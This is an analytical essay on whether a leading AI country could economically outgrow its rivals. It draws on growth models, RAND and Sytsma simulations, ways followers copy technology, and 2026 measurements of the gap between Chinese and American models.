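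Taken literally, the equation gives the leader infinite output after 16 years and 8 months. No economy can do that, but a limit on growth rates would not stop the leader from pulling far ahead. If no economy can double more than once a year, the leader reaches that limit after about 15 years, doubles eight times before the follower reaches it, and ends up more than 300 times as large as the follower. A limit on size would help the follower much more, because the leader would stop growing when it ran out of resources or of technology to discover, and the follower would catch up.

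The equation leaves out nearly everything that connects one country to another. Davidson's own objections are mostly about putting those connections back.

### Trade, chips and the 49 percent

The equation assumes that countries don't trade with each other. When they do, growth depends on the size of the trading bloc. Suppose one country has 40 percent of world output and two others have 30 percent each. If none of them trade, the first outgrows each of the others. But if the other two trade freely with each other, they form a bloc with 60 percent of world output, and the first country falls behind. A country or bloc needs more than half of world output to be sure of outgrowing everyone else.

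The United States produces about a quarter of world output. In his Forethought essay, Davidson finds it plausible that AGI would raise that share above half before the long acceleration in growth begins. He calculates that if AI had the same effect on America's share as industrialisation had on Britain's, it would reach about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output, so they would not need to grow first, but they would have to stay together and agree to exclude the rest of the world.

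His next objection is that no country is self-sufficient. Output in the equation is a single number, but in reality it consists of roads, solar panels, robots and chipmaking machines, and no country makes all of them. If the United States cut off trade, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about making chip equipment before it could produce more advanced chips. Davidson answers that the leader could withstand the loss. If ending trade cut every country's output to a third, a leader with more than half of the total would still have more than half. The leader could also separate gradually, or use the threat of separation to obtain a trade deal that protects its lead. And if economies are doubling every year, one bad year matters little compared with permanent dominance.

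The answer depends on both sides losing roughly the same share of their output. Suppose the leader produces 55 percent of world output and loses two-thirds of it, while the rest of the world loses only half of its own. The leader falls to about 18 percent of the original world total and the others to about 22, so the leader no longer has a majority. The rest of the world might well suffer less, because it contains most of the world's factories and workers. A leader whose advantage is mainly in cognitive labour needs foreign factories more than a leader with factories of its own, at least until it has built enough robots.

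Davidson also considers whether followers could copy the leader's technology, which is the objection he finds hardest to answer.

The last objection is that a bloc that outgrows the rest could itself split. Suppose 100 people have equal shares of the economy, and 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could try to do the same to the other 25, and people who foresaw this might refuse to join. Davidson thinks a bloc could hold together if its members share an ideology, such as democracy, that no smaller group within it could use to justify a split. A single country has less to worry about, because its government can stop half of its economy from breaking away. He also suggests that members might accept the risk of being excluded later, or use AI to make binding commitments. These last two suggestions are weaker, and nobody has yet shown how an AI system would bind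 a government that had changed its mind.

A company's chance of outgrowing the rest of the world likewise depends heavily on how fast its physical capital can grow. Davidson imagines a company with a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of physical capital, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. If rivals will catch up in nine months, the company's capital must double every month to overtake the rest of the world's in time. He originally thought this unlikely because he expected capital to take about a year to double just after AGI. He later noted that a software intelligence explosion might produce AI capable enough to make the company's success more plausible.

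### Resources in space

If the leader eventually hits the limits of technology, its economic dominance could be temporary even if the rest of the argument is correct. Davidson answers that the leader could use its lead to take something followers cannot make for themselves, such as the sun's energy. Less than a billionth of that energy reaches the Earth, so a country that could build in space and captured the rest would control more than 99.9 percent of the energy in the solar system.

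Claiming resources in space could preserve a country's lead without increasing it. Suppose a country has 90 percent of world output when space industry becomes possible, and it takes 90 percent of the resources in space. Its share stays the same, but when other countries reach the same level of technology, they have only a tenth of the resources to apply it to, so they can't catch up.

Whether space could also turn a moderate lead into an overwhelming one depends on how countries can claim its resources. If the first to arrive can take everything, a country with 60 percent of world output might end up with nearly all of the solar system. Davidson leaves this open. Other countries would presumably see it coming, and he notes that they might not stand by while another country gained the means to dominate them, although the leader could try promising to respect their sovereignty. That promise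 would have to hold for as long as the resources lasted, which for the sun is billions of years.

The space argument doesn't require violence, and neither does outgrowing the rest of the world on Earth. Davidson set military intervention aside to find out whether a country could leave its rivals behind by economic means alone.

### The economists' case against an explosion

Most economists doubt that growth will accelerate so much, mainly because production consists of many tasks that depend on one another. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that a desktop computer now gives each of us about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, yet we are not 100 million times as productive, since someone still has to decide what to calculate.

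Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, build a model around such "weak links". In its simplest form, total output Y depends on the output of each task, Yi:

*Y = (Σ Yi^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))*

σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When it is below 1, every task is essential. If σ is one half and there are ten tasks, each with an output of 100, total output is 10. If AI makes five of the tasks unlimited, the total only doubles, to 20. If AI makes nine unlimited, the total reaches 100 and stays there until somebody improves the tenth.

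Jones and Tonetti's reading of history supports the idea that automation drives growth. They calculate that American businesses would have lost 87 percent of their productivity growth up to 2023 if they had frozen the set of automated tasks in 1950. Machines improve much faster than people do, so the gains come from moving more tasks to machines. To measure which tasks firms had automated in each year, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool, a step they call heroic.

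The paper then projects growth under two versions of the model. If AI continues the broad historical pattern, annual growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes and income becomes infinite around 2060. The explosion comes only when automation reaches the last weak links. The paper is preliminary and its numbers may change, but the gap between the two versions is much too wide for small revisions to close.

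So the economists' model does not rule out explosive growth. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the disagreement largely to how seriously each side takes these bottlenecks. On the optimistic side, Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), predicted growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 after hearing Jones speak, against 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario, mainly because he expects automation to come earlier.

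Other models differ on whether the weak links last. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines keep getting better at the tasks they can only just do, so automation eventually spreads to everything and outpaces the Baumol effect, the tendency of slow-improving activities to take up a growing share of the economy. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) finds that physical work can remain a bottleneck after machines take over cognitive work. But if computing power grows without limit, the bottleneck lasts only if at least one essential physical task can't be automated with any finite amount of it. Such a task is hard to name in steelmaking, but easier in care, teaching or the arts, where people may want a human.

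Binder relies on this difference, because his automated economy produces machinery, metals and energy, and can keep doing so whether or not robots ever replace babysitters. If people must still do one task in 20, he adds, the workers freed from the other 19 can move to it, and production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of workers. That assumes people can retrain and that many people can do the remaining task. If the task required a few thousand specialists to maintain chipmaking machines, it would limit production much more than a task requiring the same number of hours of ordinary labour.

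Regulation could also hold growth back, for example by keeping robots out of workplaces. Binder replies that a state that bans robots loses its factories to a state that allows them. The same reasoning applies to countries, so a follower has a strong reason to automate even if its citizens dislike the idea.

The distinction between physical output and GDP may matter more for national power than the growth forecasts do, because a rival would care about how many drones and ships a country builds. GDP also counts services such as haircuts and hospital care, which could keep measured growth modest even while the output of drones and ships doubled every year or two.

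### RAND's simulations

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND report, estimates what autonomous AI would be worth to an advanced economy over the 20 years to 2045. It compares two extreme cases. In "Tool World", AI helps human workers and researchers but never replaces them. In "Agent World", AI systems can do any job a person can, conduct research independently and increase in number as the economy buys more computing power. Both cases start from American data for 2025.

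He ran the model 1,000 times, drawing the uncertain quantities from wide ranges. In these runs, one AI agent does the work of 1 to 10 people. The economy invests 0.3 to 10 percent of its output in computing each year, and the price of computing falls 15 percent a year until it reaches a floor. New ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates, as they have in the past.

| Scenario | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth | Mean output in 2045, relative to no AI |
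|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

On average, Agent World's economy in 2045 is 3.55 times the size of Tool World's. A few runs with explosive growth pull that average up, including some in which Agent World's economy ends up several orders of magnitude larger. At the median growth rates, the ratio would be only about 1.65. In 2 percent of runs, where agents are inefficient and computing is scarce, Agent World does slightly worse.

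Suppose a leader with a quarter of world output becomes an Agent World while the rest of the world remains a Tool World. Its share would rise to about 35 percent by 2045 at the median growth rates, or to about 54 percent at the average ratio of 3.55, just past the half needed to meet Davidson's threshold. This calculation is rough because Sytsma modelled a single economy with no trade, copying or rivals, and followers would be unlikely to do nothing for 20 years.

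The high average comes from runs in which AI agents made up 90 percent or more of the research workforce. In those runs, Agent World was growing at least 25 percentage points a year faster than Tool World by 2045. Growth improved only a little in runs where agents made up less than a quarter of the workforce. The result depended most on how many AI workers a given amount of computing can support, and Sytsma let that number vary by a factor of 1,000 because nobody knows it.

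He also assumed that AI labour substitutes perfectly for human labour, including physical work, and that the AI is safe and obedient. The simulations therefore estimate the value of automation if it succeeds, and include none of the weak links that Jones and Tonetti describe. Even with these generous assumptions, the typical run looks like two decades of the rapid catch-up growth East Asia has already had, and only the extreme runs produce anything like Davidson's curve.

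Productivity figures so far look ordinary. Sytsma started his simulations with productivity growth of 0.9 percent a year to match official data, and overall American growth has stayed near 2 percent for 150 years. Jones and Tonetti cite forecasts of less than 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year over the next decade. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) predicts that the effects on total growth will look modest for years, perhaps for a couple of decades.

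Ordinary GDP figures are weak evidence against an explosion. In most of Sytsma's runs the two worlds take 10 to 15 years to separate clearly, and in Jones and Tonetti's faster version growth explodes only after the last tasks are automated. Robot production, factory construction and the share of physical tasks that still need people would probably show an explosion coming sooner than GDP would.

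## Whether rivals can catch up by copying, stealing and trading

In the growth models where one country outgrows the rest, each country discovers its own technology, but in practice a follower can copy. China and Japan grew far faster than the United States for much of the late twentieth century, largely by adopting methods that others had already developed. In his Forethought essay, Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading.

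How hard it would be for a rival to catch up depends on what it obtains. It can get a trained model, the method for training it or the factory that makes the chips without getting the other two.

### What a follower can get, and how

The easiest thing for rivals to copy is the knowledge that something works. OpenAI's announcement of its reasoning model o1 included a graph of how the model improved as it used more computing power on each answer. Davidson thinks the announcement by itself made similar systems much easier to reproduce, presumably because rival researchers no longer had to guess which idea to pursue. The Chinese company DeepSeek then built its R1 model by copying American training techniques and improving on them. But a graph doesn't show the training data or the failed experiments, and rivals also need chips.

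Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it has learned in training, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that nobody can recall such a model once others have downloaded it. Those users have a finished product and, unlike buyers of a closed model, don't depend on its developer. A leader that wanted to protect its advantage would not publish its best weights, though, and the strongest open models that AISI tested this year came from China.

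A rival can also send questions to a closed model and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Any paying customer can try it. Distillation copies only the behaviour the seller offers, so it may miss whatever the seller blocks. The Decoder suggested distillation as a possible reason why Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did much worse than leading American models at exploiting software flaws. If that is right, Moonshot may have had few good answers about exploiting flaws to train on.

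Researchers who change jobs take unwritten knowledge with them, such as which approaches failed and how to rescue a large training run. America has long benefited from such moves, but The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* reports that the number of AI researchers moving to the country has fallen by about 89 percent since 2017. A new employee's knowledge of a former employer goes out of date, and would do so faster if AI systems were doing the research there.

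A rival that steals the weights gets an exact copy of the leader's system, but not the computers to run it. Even with identical models, China could run only about a fifth as many copies as the United States on Segal's figures, which matters a great deal if the copies are workers or AI researchers. The stolen model also falls behind as the leader improves its own. If the leader doubles its effective compute every month and a half, a rival that takes three months to start using the weights is already behind by a factor of four.

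Finally, a rival can buy the leader's products and take them apart. Davidson thinks it is unrealistic to keep every chip, phone or robot out of another country's hands. Taking a product apart reveals a lot about its design but much less about how to mass-produce it.

| Channel | What the follower gets | What it still needs | Whether the leader can close the channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published results | The idea, and proof that it works | Chips, data and engineering work | Mostly, though a product on sale still shows what is possible |
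| Open-weight models | A finished model | Chips to run it, and the skill to build the next one | Only for its own models |
| Training on outputs | Behaviour that the seller offers | A model to train, chips, and whatever the seller blocks | Partly, by watching or limiting customers |
| Hired staff | Unwritten know-how | Chips, a team, and news of later progress | Partly |
| Stolen weights | An exact copy of the model | Chips to run it, and the skill to build the next one | Only with very good security |
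| Purchased products | The design, and some working machines | Tools, suppliers and production experience | Hardly, if it sells them widely |

### Davidson's German factories

Davidson's main reason to expect AGI to spread is commercial. AGI would give its owner abundant cognitive labour, which earns the most when combined with manual workers, machines and raw materials. Most of these are outside the United States, so American AI companies would compete fiercely to sell their services abroad.

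Davidson takes Germany as his example. An American AI system instructs German workers on how to build new kinds of robots in existing German factories. If one company controls the AI, it can charge a monopoly price and keep most of the gain, but if several companies compete, the price falls and the German firms keep most of the gain. In both cases the robots are built in Germany and then help to build the next generation there. The same thing happens in every other country with factories and workers. Davidson therefore expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States, even if the American lead in AI is large. The American government could ban foreign sales of AI, but American companies would lose much of their revenue and might lose their customers to Chinese AI.

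Davidson points out that a factory's location doesn't determine who controls it. American companies might gradually buy up the world's physical capital. They might also instruct their AI systems not to help foreign firms copy the technology. A German plant that only an American model can run is less useful to Germany than one that German engineers understand.

Germany would have some power, though. Its government could tax the plant or, in a crisis, seize it. Firms with rare skills could also bargain. ASML, for example, could demand a large share of the profits from any machines that the leader's AI helped it improve, or it could wait and make a deal with the follower instead. If the AI company worked around ASML, it would lose some of its lead.

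### Kokotajlo's argument, and his correction

The best-known argument that a lead could survive diffusion, forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), predates Davidson's essay. It assumes a future in which AI changes the world as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo thought that a great power 30 years ahead of all others during the industrial era could have conquered the world. At the higher speeds, he argued, a lead of about four months to three years should be worth as much, and companies already have leads of that size.

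Kokotajlo then argued that such a lead could last because copying, stealing and trading would not speed up to match. Spies and leakers would still be humans working inside human institutions. Even with spies in the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union made its first bomb four years after the United States did. The leader also would not have to sell its inventions to stay in business. DeepMind was losing about a billion dollars a year at the time, and its parent company kept funding it. Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30 percent chance that a single AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage in this kind of future.

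In his scenario, leaks and sales cut the leader's head start from a year to six months, but by then six months bring as much progress as 15 to 150 years of the industrial era. At his own multiples of 10 and 100, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years, so the higher range is possible only if progress has sped up further. Five years would be well short of the 30 he thought sufficient.

He later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that his original argument contained a more serious mistake, because it confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the leader has 100 secret ideas and the follower picks up 100 new ideas a year, so the leader is a year ahead. If research speeds up tenfold everywhere and most of the results are public, the follower picks up 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 100 secrets put the leader only about five weeks ahead. To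 stay a year ahead, the leader would need 1,000 secrets.

He compares the situation to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If a leader gets 90 percent of its new ideas from public research, most of what speeds it up helps its rival equally, and the time gap shrinks.

The correction weakens Kokotajlo's argument most if progress is spread across the world and mostly public, and least if one country's laboratories produce nearly all of their own progress, as they might in an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo guessed that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably still get far enough ahead. He still expected leaks and spying to speed up less than AI research, but he was no longer sure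 that this difference would be enough.

### Whether AI would speed up copying too

AI could speed up copying as well as invention. Suppose the leader releases a new generation of a machine every 12 months, and a rival's engineers need 12 months to take one apart and reproduce it. Each copy is then one generation old when it is finished. If AI lets the leader release a new generation every three months, and the rival's engineers work no faster than before, each copy will be four generations old. If the rival has AI that doubles its engineers' speed, the copies will be two generations old. If its AI is as good as the leader's, they will be one generation old again.

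There is no obvious reason why AI should help inventors more than imitators. An imitator can start from clues such as a working product or a public demonstration, but needs AI good enough to use them. During a fast software explosion, a system six months behind the leader's might be much worse at reverse engineering, so copying would be least effective just when the leader's advantage was growing.

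The follower would have better AI after its own software explosion, but this would come too late if the leader had already built an enormous robot economy. If industry still had years of growth ahead, the follower would have time to copy the leader's machines. Binder's simulation of the transition supports this slower timetable.

Physical work also limits how far the leader can get ahead of its imitators. AI might design a better robot in a day, but both the leader and its imitators would still have to build factories to produce it. Since China builds factories much faster than most Western countries, Chinese firms could copy an American design and produce the robot first.

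Spying, by contrast, might become harder. A laboratory staffed by AI systems would have few employees to bribe, and a leader with better AI could probably defend its networks better. But tighter security would not stop rivals from learning a good deal from what the leader chooses to publish and sell.

### Selling access or withholding it

Suppose the leader has 60 percent of a world economy of 100, and a foreign sale would make it 10 richer and its customers 15 richer. The leader would then have 70 out of 125, or 56 percent. Any company would make that sale, and so would a government that wanted its citizens to be better off. Only a government that cared more about its share of the world economy than about its income would forbid it.

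This is why Davidson doubts that a leader would hold back diffusion by default. Its government would have to spend years blocking sales that its own companies wanted to make. An American government would also have to shut friendly democracies out of trade and make its own people poorer, which would offend many Americans. But Davidson sees two ways it could happen. A small group might seize power and use obedient AI systems to run the government and the economy, which would let it stop any trade it disliked. Or the United States and its allies might restrict access to AGI together in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. China could lead a similar bloc if it were ahead.

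A leader that withholds its AI from sale also gives up growth. The leader Kokotajlo describes relies on patient investors, which would be harder during a boom. If rivals sell their AI and double their income every year, an investor who can afford to fund the leader in the first year may be too small to do so by the third. A government could fund a secret project more easily because it can tax the whole boom.

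A leader can sell some of what it has and keep the rest. It can sell a model's answers without handing over the model, as search companies show results without revealing how they rank pages. It can also sell last year's model while using its best one for its own research. Rivals could still learn from the older model, but it would be out of date. They would also struggle to tell how far behind they were, since outsiders can only compare the models that companies let them test.

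### Chips and dependence on foreign suppliers

The United States and its allies already restrict exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Davidson thinks extending these controls is the most likely way for a group of countries to outgrow its rivals. Chips are a natural target because most of the other ways of catching up don't supply them. A research paper or a stolen model costs almost nothing to copy, but a large data centre needs many thousands of chips that only a few factories in the world can make.

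Chinese companies have stayed close to the frontier despite a shortage of chips. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scores 148.2 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, close to the 150.0 of OpenAI's GPT-5, released the previous August. Epoch estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh of the computing power used to train GPT-5, and less than an eightieth of that used for xAI's Grok 4, which scored slightly lower than Kimi K2.5. Epoch labels its computing estimates for both American models speculative, so the ratios are rough.

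A follower can apparently match a six-month-old model with much less hardware, through better methods, imitation or both. Getting to the frontier first may take far more hardware. Running a model for a whole economy also takes far more, and that is where a shortage of chips could hurt most.

Controls also give the follower a strong reason to build its own chip industry. Davidson expects China to benefit from what the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC has already worked out. If China builds a successful chip industry, the leader loses a customer and its leverage. Controls are therefore better suited to a leader that expects to need only a few years' advantage than to one that hopes to stay ahead indefinitely.

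Most countries have neither advanced chips nor a leading model, so they would have to buy access. They could gain a lot without paying for the research. But the supplier could raise the price, change the model or cut them off, and a country that had replaced much of its workforce with rented AI would find it hard to refuse the supplier's demands. A downloaded open-weight model would remove some of that pressure because, as AISI notes, its developer can't alter or withdraw it. The country would still need chips to run the model, and a seller willing to replace them when they wore out.

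### The gap in 2026

Critics of the race argue that the lead is too short-lived to be worth much. This is the first of three objections that Abiri (2025) raises in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* to what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should drop its safety rules to win. AI is software, so it spreads quickly. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Abiri concludes that giving up safety permanently for an advantage that disappears within months makes no sense.

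Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) supports his reading of the trend. It finds that the gap between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely", but warns that people increasingly question the benchmarks' reliability. Fortune (2026) traces the change through Arena scores, which rate chatbots against one another by asking people which of two answers they prefer. In May 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000. Voters have trouble telling two models apart once both handle everyday questions well.

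Harder tests still show a gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones. The table lists comparisons from AISI, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American government. Because the strongest open models are mostly Chinese and the best closed ones are American, the results are a fair but inexact guide to the gap between the two countries.

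| Published | Source | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open models, overall | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open models since January, overall | 4 months, or 8 index points |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | Similar to a model about 6 months older |
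| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's study is the most detailed on cyber. It gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and had them attack simulated networks with no defenders. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched American models released four months earlier. On the 32-step attack, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had found gaps of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so by this measure China was catching up.

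AISI also warned against extrapolating. In April 2026 two American models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had seen, and nobody knew whether open models would make similar gains. The early signs are mixed. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 in a joint test by AISI and CAISI but was well behind the leading American models. CAISI cautions that its estimate for Kimi K3 comes from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. Epoch's October figure is near the upper end of the range AISI found in July, although the two use different tests.

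Epoch's result from May also shows that the size of the gap between open and closed models depends on the unit. Epoch puts the average lag at four months, but it compares the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The lag in months measures how long ago closed models were where open models are now, while the gap in points measures how far closed models have moved since. As with Kokotajlo's cars, a short lag can mean a large gap when progress is fast.

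Over the past year, the gap has neither vanished nor clearly started to widen by itself. This is good evidence for Abiri's view of the leads countries have had so far. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because American companies sold access to their best models for most of that time, and followers could learn from them. A country with AGI could instead keep its best system to itself and use it to speed up its research.

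### Why a small gap in models can hide a large gap in use

How much a lead of a few months matters depends on the task. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, despite the attention it got in January 2025. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and other tasks that have earned Anthropic its revenue. Once a model is good enough for a task, a better one adds little, and customers may care more about price. In AISI's tests, a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek's model got less far. For a long task that one mistake can ruin, the better model may be worth 70 times the price.

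Countries also differ in how many copies of an AI model they can afford to run. According to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S.*, private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in the United States in 2025, 23 times China's $12.4 billion. The true ratio is smaller, by an uncertain amount, because China also invests through state funds. If America spends several times as much on chips and data centres, it can run several times as many AI workers, even if Chinese models are just as good.

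China has the advantage in factories. It installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, by CIW's account of the Stanford data. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as pursuing different kinds of progress from their American rivals, partly because of constraints on their industry and partly because of Beijing's priorities. Davidson's argument about Germany applies even more strongly to China, which already has the factories and workers and can run them with a Chinese model a few months behind the best, without asking an American company for access.

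## A model of when a lead widens and when it closes

Rivals shrink a technological lead by copying and investing, but the leader's gains can help it make further gains. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, models both forces together to find out when each is stronger. The model tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower, whereas his earlier simulations for RAND followed a single economy with no rivals.

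A decisive economic advantage depends on whether the gap between the leader and its rival is widening or closing, not on how large it is. A country with ten times its rival's income lacks a decisive advantage if the gap is closing by itself. Neither the term nor the model covers military or political power.

### The gaps and the equations

The model has up to four gaps:

- Technology quality is how productive each unit of labour is, whether human or AI.
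- Deployment is how much AI labour the economy puts to work.
- Hardware is the chips, data centres and electricity available to run AI.
- Capital is all other equipment and buildings. This gap needs its own equation only when investment responds slowly.

Sytsma measures every gap as a natural logarithm. A gap of 0 means the two countries are equal, 0.7 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much.

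In the simplest case, hardware is ample and investment quickly follows productivity. Two equations then describe the contest:

*Δx′ = φ + λx Δx + β Δz*

*Δz′ = ξ + ρ Δx + λz Δz*

- Δx is the technology gap and Δz is the deployment gap. A prime mark means the change per year.
- φ and ξ are the leader's head start, which adds to each gap for a limited time.
- λx is the effect of the technology gap on its own growth. It is negative if copying closes the gap. It is positive if better AI speeds up the leader's AI research by more than copying helps the follower, which is how the model represents an intelligence explosion.
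- λz is the same effect for the deployment gap, and is always negative in the simulations.
- β is how much the wider use of AI improves the technology, through experience and data.
- ρ is how much better technology increases the use of AI.

The gap in income per person is then Δx + Δz. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so an American lead would be smaller in total output than in income per person.

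Once the head start has faded, φ and ξ are zero and the other terms decide the outcome. If λx is positive, the gaps grow. If λx and λz are both negative, the gaps still grow when

*β × ρ > λx × λz*

The left side is the strength of a loop in which better AI leads to wider use, and wider use leads to better AI. The right side reflects how fast each gap would close without that loop. A lead can therefore widen without an intelligence explosion, even while rivals keep copying the technology.

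### One lead that closes and one that widens

Sytsma illustrates the model with several sets of values. In his "scaling wall", λx and λz are both −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The loop's strength is 0.005, compared with 0.0625 for catching up, so the gap closes. In his "development flywheel", rivals catch up almost as fast, with λx and λz both at −0.2, but β and ρ are both 0.9. The loop's strength is 0.81, compared with 0.04 for catching up, so the gap widens.

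In both examples the leader gains 0.5 a year for six months. Ignoring feedback during those months, that puts it 0.25, or 28 percent, ahead in both technology and deployment. The technology gap then begins to change at these yearly rates:

*Scaling wall: (−0.25 × 0.25) + (0.05 × 0.25) = −0.05*

*Development flywheel: (−0.2 × 0.25) + (0.9 × 0.25) = +0.175*

The table shows the leader's income per person over time, as a multiple of the follower's. The figures come from both equations, on the assumption that the head start ends abruptly and hardware never runs short.

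| Years after the head start | Scaling wall | Development flywheel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| 1 | 1.52 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 1.34 | 59 |
| 5 | 1.23 | over 15 million |

The last figure is absurd, and it comes from the form of the equations. The gap is the logarithm of the income ratio, and in the flywheel that logarithm doubles about once a year, so the ratio roughly squares every year. No real economy could do this for long. In the model, a shortage of hardware is the first thing to slow it down.

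### How a hardware shortage can protect the leader

The hardware gap, Δh, has its own equation, in which Δy is the income gap:

*Δh′ = ψ + μ Δy + λh Δh*

Here ψ is the leader's head start in hardware, μ is how strongly extra income turns into extra hardware, and λh is the rate at which the hardware gap would otherwise close. If the deployment gap grows larger than the hardware gap, the leader doesn't have enough machines to run all the AI it wants to use. A new term, −τ(Δz − Δh), then pulls the deployment gap back towards the hardware gap, and the technology improves only through AI that is actually running. With fast investment and λx below zero, the lead still widens if

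*β × μ > λx × (λh + μ)*

In the flywheel example, λh is −0.2 and μ is 0.1, which gives 0.09 on the left and 0.02 on the right. If the hardware gap also starts at 0.25, the leader has about 4 times the follower's income per person after five years and 22 times after ten. The leader gets 100 times ahead in about twelve and a half years, compared with just over three when hardware is unlimited.

So the shortage delays the leader a lot, but it limits what the follower can gain by copying. To catch up, the follower has to buy more hardware, and the leader can outspend it. Sytsma calculates that a leader with 100 times the follower's income that puts 10 percent of its own income into hardware would spend ten times the follower's entire output every year.

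This protection depends on how much the leader reinvests. If every other flywheel value stays the same, the lead widens during a shortage only when μ is above about 0.036. On Sytsma's scale, that means investing an extra 3.6 percent or so of output in AI infrastructure each year. He puts the world's current spending on cloud infrastructure at a few tenths of a percent of output. At that rate of reinvestment, the lead would close if hardware were short but explode if it were plentiful.

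Slow investment affects when the leader's income rises more than how far it rises. With capital's share of income at 0.3, a productivity lead immediately produces 70 percent of its eventual effect on the logarithm of income, and the rest arrives as the leader builds more factories and equipment. If capital depreciates at 10 percent a year, half of the rest arrives in about ten years. The model has four cases, which combine fast or slow investment with ample or scarce hardware.

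| | Hardware is ample | Hardware is scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Investment responds fast | The loop between technology and use decides the outcome | The loop from income to hardware to technology decides it |
| Investment responds slowly | The same condition applies as with fast investment, but the income gap appears later | Hardware, technology and capital all interact, with delays |

A contest can move between these cases. A leader that begins with ample hardware usually runs short of it as the use of AI grows.

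### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing each uncertain parameter from a range in which every value was equally likely.

| Parameter | Range | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|
| λx, technology gap's own effect | −0.30 to 0.50 | How fast research loses its value, and estimates of a software intelligence explosion |
| λz, deployment gap's own effect | −0.36 to −0.09 | The spread of smartphones |
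| λh, hardware gap's own effect | −0.37 to −0.10 | Time taken to build chip factories and data centres |
| μ, income to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 | Spending from today's level up to a wartime mobilisation |
| τ, strength of a hardware shortage | 0.1 to 0.9 | A deliberately wide range |
| β and ρ, the technology and deployment loop | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| φ, ξ and ψ, the head start | 0 to 1 | Chosen to include extreme head starts |

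Half the runs used fast investment and half used slow, with equal numbers of runs for head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months. At the top of the range, a two-year head start puts the leader about seven times ahead even without feedback. The table shows the percentage of runs with each outcome after 20 years.

| Head start | Investment | Lead closes | Lead widens, but to less than 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
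|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4 | 33.8 | 45.8 |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6 | 37.6 | 38.8 |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2 | 27.0 | 52.8 |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2 | 33.0 | 44.8 |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6 | 22.8 | 56.6 |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0 | 34.4 | 45.6 |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6 | 16.4 | 62.0 |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2 | 21.4 | 58.4 |

A longer head start makes a 100-fold gap more common but hardly changes how often the lead closes, because neither of the model's conditions for widening depends on the head start. In the middle outcome, the lead widens, but the leader is on average only about 30 percent richer than the follower after 20 years.

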